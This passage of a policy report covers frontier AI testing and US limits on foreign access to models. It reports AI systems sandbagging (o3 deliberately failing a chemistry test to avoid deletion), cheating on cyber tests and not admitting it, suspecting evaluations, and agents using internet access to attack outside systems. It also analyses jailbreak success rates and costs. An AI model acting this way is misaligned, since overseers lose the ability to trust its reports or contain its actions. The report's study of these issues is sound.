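Tests also become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in UK AISI's short suite, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the suite can no longer measure the upper limit of such a model's ability. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate within months. Officials whose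 review depends on a benchmark threshold therefore have to keep replacing the benchmark.

Governments have published less about biology. UK AISI has studied chemistry and biology as well as hacking in its work on more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. It recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right, so the test measures the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge of biology. CAISI's general science exam includes biology, but all five models it listed scored between 90 and 96 per cent, so the exam barely separates them.

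OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent evaluator and not a government body, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model it released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the biology classifiers off, the model scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. SecureBio also had the model reproduce published biological AI tools on its own from the scientific papers, and some of its versions outperformed the originals.

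Neither result shows that an amateur could make a pathogen with the model's help. An uplift study gives more direct evidence, because it compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, considers such studies strong evidence of real-world risk but notes that they need human subjects and a lot of time, so they rarely fit between the end of training and a launch.

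### Measuring how well safeguards hold

The simplest safeguard test counts how often a model complies with requests it should refuse. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious requests, first unmodified and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, even though it was building working exploits. Someone who ran only the first test would therefore have rated the safeguards far too highly. Defenders also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is real, so a developer can't simply train a model to refuse all such work.

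The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful abilities, reports the chance that a single attack succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At the lower rate, someone who made a hundred attempts would have about a 76 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent.

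A test that finds no bypass at all is harder to interpret. Take an invented example with round numbers, in which testers make 3,000 attempts and every one fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

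$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

If all $n$ attempts fail, the success rate is probably below $3/n$. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

If users made a million attempts to get round the safeguards after release, a success rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 1,000 successes. The test sets only a ceiling, so the true number could be much lower, but it could also be substantial. If the true rate were 0.01 per cent, the testers would still have had about a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing, and the million attempts would produce around 100 successes. Testers would need about three million attempts without a bypass to lower the ceiling to one expected success per million.

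This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the safeguards stay the same, and that testers attack about as well as users will. Attempts are not independent when testers make thousands of small variations on one idea, because if one fails the others probably will too. The problem is worse after launch, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and everybody who copies it succeeds nearly every time.

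The assumption about skill matters most. Suppose that 1,000 of the million attempts come from experts who succeed 5 per cent of the time, and that everyone else always fails. The experts would then succeed about 50 times. Testers with only ordinary skill could make 3,000 attempts, or 3 million, and never see a success, so the ceiling they calculate would be meaningless for the experts, who matter most. If the testers are more skilled than nearly all users, the ceiling overstates the danger from the general public. Counting successes can also overstate harm, since narrow jailbreaks can be harmless.

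For this reason, expert testers often measure how much effort a reliable bypass takes. UK AISI times how long its own attackers need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute had still found some way past every system it tested. Finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

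*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, compared four leading models and found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost less than an estimated 14,000 dollars. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cost in hours or dollars is more useful to a reviewer than a success rate, because it helps to show which attackers the safeguards would stop. A bored teenager won't spend 14,000 dollars on a jailbreak, but a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service easily could.

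### Comparison with models already on sale

A dangerous ability in a new model matters less if attackers can already get it elsewhere. In April 2026, only Mythos Preview could complete the simulation The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by late July four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights were about to become public, completed it in 1 of 10. A reviewer who saw a new model complete the simulation in April had found an ability no customer could buy, but the same result in August would have been a weak reason to hold a model back.

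How new an ability looks depends on the test. On CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI noted that sceptics had used such results to argue that Anthropic was exaggerating. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points. Kimi K3 looks closer to the frontier on the simulated network than on exploit building, where it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. So a reviewer has to compare models on the ability that causes the concern and check how reliably each one shows it.

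The comparison also has to include safeguards. The closed models were tested with their system-level safeguards disabled, but customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

Such findings go out of date quickly. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

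If reviewers relied on this comparison alone, however, they would let almost anything through. Each developer could argue that its model is only a little more dangerous than a competitor's last one. After five such releases, the public would have a far more dangerous model, though no one had approved an increase that large. Reviewers could guard against this by also comparing each new model with those available on a fixed earlier date. The NSA's classified threshold might serve that purpose if officials do not raise it whenever more capable models appear.

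### Models that suspect a test

All this testing relies on a model behaving much the same under test as it will in use. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-launch test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so the 96 per cent does not measure how many results were wrong. Anthropic's own figure comes closer. Its investigators looked at the model's internal activity during behavioural audits, and in 43 per cent of transcripts they linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The share for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, rightly objects that the company gives little or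 no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether to discount the results slightly or disregard them entirely.

Ability tests are vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test and a note suggesting that they would delete high-scoring models. The model worked out the right answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but it doesn't show that sandbagging is common, because the researchers had planted an unusually strong motive.

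Awareness of being tested probably distorts results most in tests of how a model behaves when it acts on its own, such as whether it deceives its users or resists being shut down. A model can pass these tests by behaving well when it detects signs that it is being watched. The review under Executive Order 14409 is less exposed to this problem because its benchmark measures cyber ability. Safeguards outside the model should be even less exposed, since a separate classifier does the blocking whether or not the main model detects a test.

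Scores can also be too high because models cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes cheated on its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The models did not reliably admit this when asked afterwards, so the institute's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a score. Cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another independent tester.

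Testers can partly correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested if they can see inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal activity while it runs, because some of this awareness never shows up in what the model writes. O'Brien wants CAISI to agree with developers on standards for this access. Developers may hesitate because it would expose some of their most valuable secrets.

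### Short access, later changes and internal use

What testers can establish depends on how much time they have. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Under the June order the government can have up to 30 days, which is long enough to run existing benchmarks, but checking for cheating or building a new test may take longer. UK AISI warns that fast release schedules could leave evaluators too little time for the checks needed for a reliable result. The amount of computing used in a test also affects the result. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, so a lower limit would have made it look weaker.

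A developer can also decline to give access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Governments that want to test models without safeguards must also be able to contain them. The institute's capacity was already reduced when Mythos 5.1 was released. In August it had disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber exercises, which covered seven models and 122 runs, had used their internet access to act against real people, and it then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

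Even a thorough test applies only to the version the testers had. After its first report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and was the first to solve a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two tests. A reviewer who approved the first checkpoint would have approved a noticeably weaker version than the second.

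Safeguards change too, sometimes because of the test. An early GPT-6.2 Astra variant with its biology classifiers off refused only 2.1 per cent of requests on one high-risk benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. This is the best argument for testing before release, since the developer fixed a weakness before any customer could use it. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI found the universal jailbreak, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Safeguards also change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to the same 542 biology prompts over time. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 per cent to about 57 per cent.

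A developer's own staff may have used a model for months before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own tests and close monitoring. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents working in a supposedly secure internal environment attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cyber tests, after an evaluation partner connected the models to the internet by mistake. One case involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

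Some models may never reach a release review, because the 30 days are counted back from a release date and a model that a company keeps for itself doesn't have one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an unreleased Anthropic system called Model 2. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5.

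### Outside assessors and published criteria

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes to the US review in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. The federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Under its first proposal, the Pentagon would designate several federally funded research and development centres as assessors, among them MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Each centre works mainly for one government sponsor, and restrictions on outside work keep it from depending on developers' money. The centres already have secure buildings and cybersecurity staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

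These centres would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less independent of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them. They could still catch a badly designed benchmark or a score inflated by cheating, and a second technical opinion on a secret test would be useful. With only prompts and answers, they would have the same difficulty as the NSA in dealing with models that detect signs of a test. Their secure facilities might make developers more willing to grant white-box access, which would help considerably.

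Adding another assessor makes the shortage of time worse, at least at first. The federation concedes that the extra step takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold Pentagon contracts. Those contracts save months of setup, but the assessors' work still has to fit into the same 30 days. A better assessment of one checkpoint also doesn't cover the next one or the developer's internal use of the model. To cover those, assessors would need to start when a company first uses a model and return after significant changes.

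The second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Outsiders could then check whether officials had picked partners for good reasons, and a hospital network or water company could find out whether it was eligible. The criteria would not improve the evidence about a model. Officials would also still have to judge each applicant's owners, suppliers and foreign connections, which a description of its functions does not reveal.

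## Limits on a developer's foreign partners

In June 2026, the South Korean carrier SK Telecom announced that it had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws. It lost access within days because US officials thought the company was too close to China. SK Telecom had invested 100 million dollars in Anthropic in 2023, and it had good reason to want the model. News of a data breach at the carrier broke in April 2025, and within about two months it had lost nearly 600,000 customers, according to The Korea Times (2025).

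### SK Telecom's access to Mythos

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing. This quadrupled the programme to roughly 200 partners, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. The new Korean members reportedly included Samsung Electronics, the memory-chip maker SK hynix and SK Telecom, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. South Korea's science ministry joined through the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA). SK Telecom announced its membership on 4 June, and a company official told Edaily that it would help strengthen the country's digital security.

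Shortly afterwards the White House asked Anthropic to end the carrier's access. Anthropic complied immediately, according to the WIRED report that Tom's Hardware summarises, and officials had not threatened export controls at that point. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* uses "told" rather than "asked", which may be closer to how the request felt. Neither side has published the request, and none of these accounts mentions a statute or a formal order behind it. Executive Order 14409 was days old, and officials had not yet written its voluntary procedure for choosing partners.

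The Washington Post reported on 15 June, citing two anonymous White House officials, that Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that officials then learned of about 50 more that were not on it. While checking the extra names, officials found a Korean telecoms company they suspected of links with China. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* both relay this account. Anthropic should have known that the list was sensitive, because the White House had earlier opposed adding 70 organisations to Mythos Preview, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

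The Post's numbers are plausible, since 111 and 50 add up to roughly the size of the June expansion. Its timing is harder to explain, because the officials said they had been considering export controls for several weeks before 12 June, but SK Telecom announced its membership only eight days before that date. Perhaps the carrier had access before Anthropic announced it, or perhaps the officials were first worried about something else. Retellings add some confusion. Kim (2026), for example, writes in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* that the early access covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview in early June.

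Gizmodo also pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Amazon had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards to the government just before the 12 June order, and a story about Anthropic's careless handling of partners draws attention away from Amazon's part. The officials had their own reasons to tell it that way. These motives don't make the account false, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

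### The evidence of ties to China

SK Telecom's own business in China earned about 1.9 million dollars in 2024 and employed seven people, according to the annual report that Tom's Hardware cites. Its earlier dealings there were much larger. In 2004 it formed a joint venture called UNISK with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. In 2006 it bought 1 billion dollars of China Unicom's convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The bonds became a stake of about 6.6 per cent, which SK Telecom sold in 2009 for 1.3 billion dollars. In a 2025 filing with the US securities regulator, it still reported an investment in UNISK worth roughly 17 million dollars.

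SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims "lack verified facts" and that it has no ties to China. Taken literally, the denial goes too far, because the company still owns part of a Chinese joint venture. That stake means SK Telecom has something to lose in China, but it doesn't give the Chinese partner any power over how SK Telecom uses an AI model.

The better argument concerns the parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Beijing could threaten those businesses to pressure the group. But that concern would apply more strongly to SK hynix, which belongs to the same group, makes chips and got Mythos in the same expansion, and none of these accounts reports a White House request to remove it. Apple, a launch partner of Glasswing, also earns far more in China than SK Telecom does. US officials could fairly answer that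 Apple is an American company within easy reach of American courts, but then their objection is partly that SK Telecom is foreign.

LG Uplus, which uses Huawei equipment in its networks, has the most concrete Chinese connection of the three big Korean carriers. It told Asia Business Daily that it had never applied for Mythos. The third carrier, KT, said an internal review had found no such problem.

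US officials have not said publicly which tie worried them, how they learned of it, or whether they thought the danger was SK Telecom's staff or its parent, though they may well have intelligence they cannot publish. No account alleges that SK Telecom misused Mythos or that anything it found reached China. The corporate records justify asking Anthropic hard questions about its partner, and possibly a suspension while it answered, but they fall far short of showing that SK Telecom was passing anything on.

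### One dispute or two

Tom's Hardware attributes the 12 June order to a separate dispute over the weakness that Amazon had reported. Anthropic's public defence is consistent with this, because it addressed the weakness itself. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known. In the Post's version the two matters are connected, because the administration had already lost trust in Anthropic over the discovery of the extra partners.

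The facts favour Anthropic's position. SK Telecom was an authorised user of Mythos, while Amazon's finding concerned what unauthorised users might extract from Fable 5. Closing the carrier's account fully resolved the first problem but didn't address the second. However, the same administration was judging both, and an official who has just found 50 partners missing from a list is less likely to accept a company's word that a jailbreak is minor. The SK Telecom affair could therefore have made the order more likely even if the two matters were separate.

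The terms of the order fit the connected version slightly better. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter put the two models under export controls for any location outside the United States and for foreign persons inside it, so an American criminal could have kept using the bypass. This is weak evidence, since export controls apply to foreigners by design and Commerce may simply have used the power it had.

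### Korean access after the order

The request about SK Telecom had affected only one company. The order of 12 June took Mythos away from every partner, including KISA, Samsung and SK hynix.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were American organisations, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the export controls four days later, but Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners. Lifting the controls therefore did not restore the Korean partners' access. On 1 July the science ministry and SK Telecom told the Korean news site iNews24 that they knew nothing beyond what Anthropic had announced. No known later report shows that SK Telecom regained access to Mythos. From 1 July it could buy Fable 5 like any other customer,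 with the cybersecurity safeguards on.

South Korea's government avoided a public quarrel. On 17 June, while both models were still off, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with the science ministry that named SK Telecom among its local partners. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic acted as though the allegation had ruled the company out.

The ministry had also joined OpenAI's access programme for governments on 26 May, but could not get GPT-5.6 Sol a month later. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) explains that US officials had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to partners the government approved. Ko's *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the ministry was in talks with both companies by 29 June. Ko describes Executive Order 14409 as requiring government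 approval, and a ministry official spoke of following the procedures "required" under it. The order creates no such requirement, though that must have been hard to tell from Seoul.

Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported blunter calls from others in South Korea for the country to develop its own foundation model and use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. South Korea has some leverage because Samsung and SK hynix are among the largest suppliers of chips for AI hardware.

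### Foreign staff

The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) reported that the order of 12 June also barred foreigners who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic and most of the press used the phrase "foreign nationals", but Axios reported that the letter used the legal term "foreign persons", which excludes permanent residents and protected refugees. If Axios is right, a Korean engineer with a green card could probably have kept working with Fable 5, while a British colleague on a temporary visa could not.

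A developer's employees can do more damage than its partners. A Glasswing partner sends prompts and reads the answers, but some employees have access to the weights, the training code and unpublished research. Someone who copied the weights could take the whole model. A government worried about China therefore has more reason to care about who works for the developer than about a partner such as a carrier in Seoul.

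Nationality is still a poor way to identify dangerous employees. The order applied equally to British and Chinese citizens but did not cover Americans, whom a foreign intelligence service could also bribe or blackmail. It also covered every use of the two models, so a foreign employee could not ask Fable 5 to edit a memo, which any member of the public could have done the day before. If any of the people who maintained Fable 5's safeguards were foreign, the order cut off their access to the model that the government wanted fixed.

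A narrower rule would protect the weights directly. The developer could let very few people copy them, require a second person to approve each copy, log every access, and vet everyone with access regardless of nationality. According to the leaked account of the August framework, officials would ask for something similar while a model is under review. Such a rule would be somewhat inconvenient for researchers, but it would not force a company to suddenly send home part of its team.

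### Foreign investors

On 10 June, around the time it lost access to Mythos, SK Telecom disclosed that it had invested more in Anthropic. Its chief executive told reporters in Tokyo that the company got the chance because it was an early investor, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것*. Samsung and SK hynix also invested. None of the accounts of the dispute mentions a US objection to these investments. The administration apparently considered SK Telecom too risky to use Anthropic's model but acceptable as a part-owner.

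The position makes some sense, because a small shareholding that brings no board seat or technical information leaves little for anyone in China to extract. The risk grows with the rights attached to the shares.

Broadly, US law lets the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, examine any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law extended this power to some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in decisions about that technology or access to non-public technical information. The committee can clear a deal, attach conditions or send it to the president, who can block it. It has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation.

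In a case similar to SK Telecom's, the chip maker Cerebras wanted to sell shares to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose earlier dealings with Chinese firms had worried members of Congress. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared the sale. The review delayed Cerebras's plans to list on the stock market. But unlike SK Telecom when it lost Mythos, the companies knew who was deciding and under which law, and they could change the terms of the deal to meet an objection.

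### Britain's early access

Foreign governments, by contrast, use models before release to test them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. Either company can end its participation, and a third party with influence over that company can ask it to do so.

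In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their latest models back from the UK AI Security Institute, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026). The press reported two reasons. The first was that US agencies should test the models before the institute did "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The second was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which drew on Reuters.

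The security reason is more serious. A new model may be able to break into American networks, so it is safer for few people to have it until defenders have patched those networks. AI agents in one of the institute's own exercises had also recently acted against real people over the internet. That would have been a good reason to ask the institute about its containment, but the developers' nationality has no bearing on how safely British officials handle a model.

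The companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kommersant adds that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. The order of events is not quite clear. Kelly, writing on 25 September in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The company may have started withholding models before the White House asked, or the White House may have asked earlier than the press knew.

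On 11 October, 16 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government meanwhile planned to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, so the two governments still disagree about a good deal.

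Britain lost the chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before launch. It kept its testers and methods, and could still test models that anyone can buy. Testing after launch is less useful because the developer may not supply a version with the safeguards off, and the public is already using the model when testers find a weakness. The institute did later test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

The request would also have harmed Americans if it had lasted. UK AISI found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that led OpenAI to update its safeguards, which protect users everywhere.

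A rule that US agencies get access first can amount to a ban on foreign testing before release if the schedule is tight. If the US government takes the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and the developer launches the next day, British testers would get no time before release. SecureBio, for comparison, needed 18 days to deliver its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The two governments don't have to take turns, because a developer can give both access to the same model at once. They could agree that Britain keeps its findings secret until American defenders have patched. RUSI, a British defence think tank, anticipated the problem in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which interpreted the June order as giving the US government an exclusive preview, part of a wider shift in which access to frontier models becomes a matter of national security instead of open politics.

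### When a limit is worth its cost

Before limiting a foreign tie, officials should identify the particular harm it could cause, so that they can look for a less restrictive measure that would prevent it. The table applies this approach to the four ties.

| Tie | Harm to prevent | Narrower measure | Cost of cutting the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom as a Glasswing partner | Flaws or exploits found with Mythos reach China | Allow work only on the carrier's own systems, shut out its affiliates and monitor use | Slower repair of a network with more than 20 million subscriptions |
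| Foreign staff | Theft of weights or training code | Restrict and log access to the weights for everyone | Lost research, including work on safeguards |
| Foreign investors | Influence over the developer; access to technical secrets | Shares without votes, board seats or technical information | Less capital |
| UK AISI as a tester | Early knowledge of dangerous abilities leaks | Testing in parallel, with agreed secrecy and containment | Weaknesses in safeguards reach the public |

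SK Telecom is the hardest of these cases to judge. It never held the weights, so it could leak only what it produced with the model, mainly a list of flaws and perhaps some working exploits. That could still hurt others, because carriers in many countries buy the same equipment. Anthropic could have monitored the carrier's requests and blocked any that went beyond the carrier's own systems, but it could not have tracked what happened to an answer after an employee read it. If officials had evidence that Chinese intelligence had people inside the company, ending its access was right. If they had only the corporate records, a narrower limit would have been enough, and they could have told the carrier what to change. SK Telecom had lost 600,000 customers to a data breach, so it would surely have given up a 17-million-dollar holding in a Chinese joint venture to get a tool like Mythos.

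A simpler remedy for the complaint about late notice is to make the developer submit names before it opens the accounts. US officials seem to have adopted this, since the government's index of withheld records shows them clearing partners from 25 June onwards. Advance submission would have caught the 50 extra names, but a partner that officials reject still has no published criteria to argue from and nobody to appeal to.

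What allied defenders lose depends on how long they wait. In Commey's model, attackers obtain a substitute for a restricted model at a rate $\lambda_S$ of 0.95 a year. If an ally goes without the model for a time $d$, the chance that attackers get a substitute in that time is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda_S d}$$

The estimate is about 5 per cent for the 18 days of the shutdown and about 38 per cent for half a year. A short suspension while officials check a partner therefore does fairly little harm, but the harm becomes substantial if nobody ends the exclusion. The estimate doesn't account for alternatives that defenders can buy. Fable 5 came back on 1 July and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, so Korean security teams had other models to use, although safeguards would have blocked some of their legitimate work.

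There is little evidence of actual harm. Ko cites a Samsung SDS survey in which 81.2 per cent of 667 Korean IT and security professionals put AI-based threats among the risks likely to affect businesses most that year. The survey measures their concern, and none of these reports identifies a break-in that Mythos would have prevented.

Limits on foreign partners can also harm the United States. According to the Korean site WhyTimes, the Glasswing roster by early June included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the financial networks SWIFT and Euroclear. American banks send payments through SWIFT, and American forces share NATO's systems, so an unpatched flaw in either is a problem for the United States too. If a limit on foreign partners delays the patch, it weakens the security it is meant to protect.

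## Withdrawing a model after launch

Withdrawing a model disrupts more people than delaying it, because customers already rely on it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the order of 12 June 2026 against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

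### From launch to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that officials had not objected. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Anthropic wrote on the night of the shutdown that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

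After the launch, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies.

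*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who gave a different version, in which Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials may already have been looking for weaknesses in Fable 5. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but did not name them.

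On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met to discuss the model. Officials had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett. They asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon. Officials later complained that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called false. A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes.

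An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. In three calls with about half a dozen officials, Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that would remove the safeguards altogether. The deadline passed with both models still running. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m. Some retellings, including The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, link the 90-minute deadline to the letter, but the gap of more than four hours between the letter and the shutdown fits Axios' version better.

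Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a Commerce Department licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, citing a copy of the letter that Reuters had seen, reported that he also warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and none of these reports describes any evidence in the letter for the risk.

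### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality because customers sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. Location is a poor substitute because anyone can disguise it with a virtual private network (VPN). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and a location filter cannot distinguish a British engineer in San Francisco from an American there. With business accounts, Anthropic may know which company is paying but not the nationality of each employee.

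With more time, Anthropic could have asked large customers to vouch for their staff, or collected identity documents as banks do. It could not do this in an evening for a product that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It faced criminal penalties for every mistake, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

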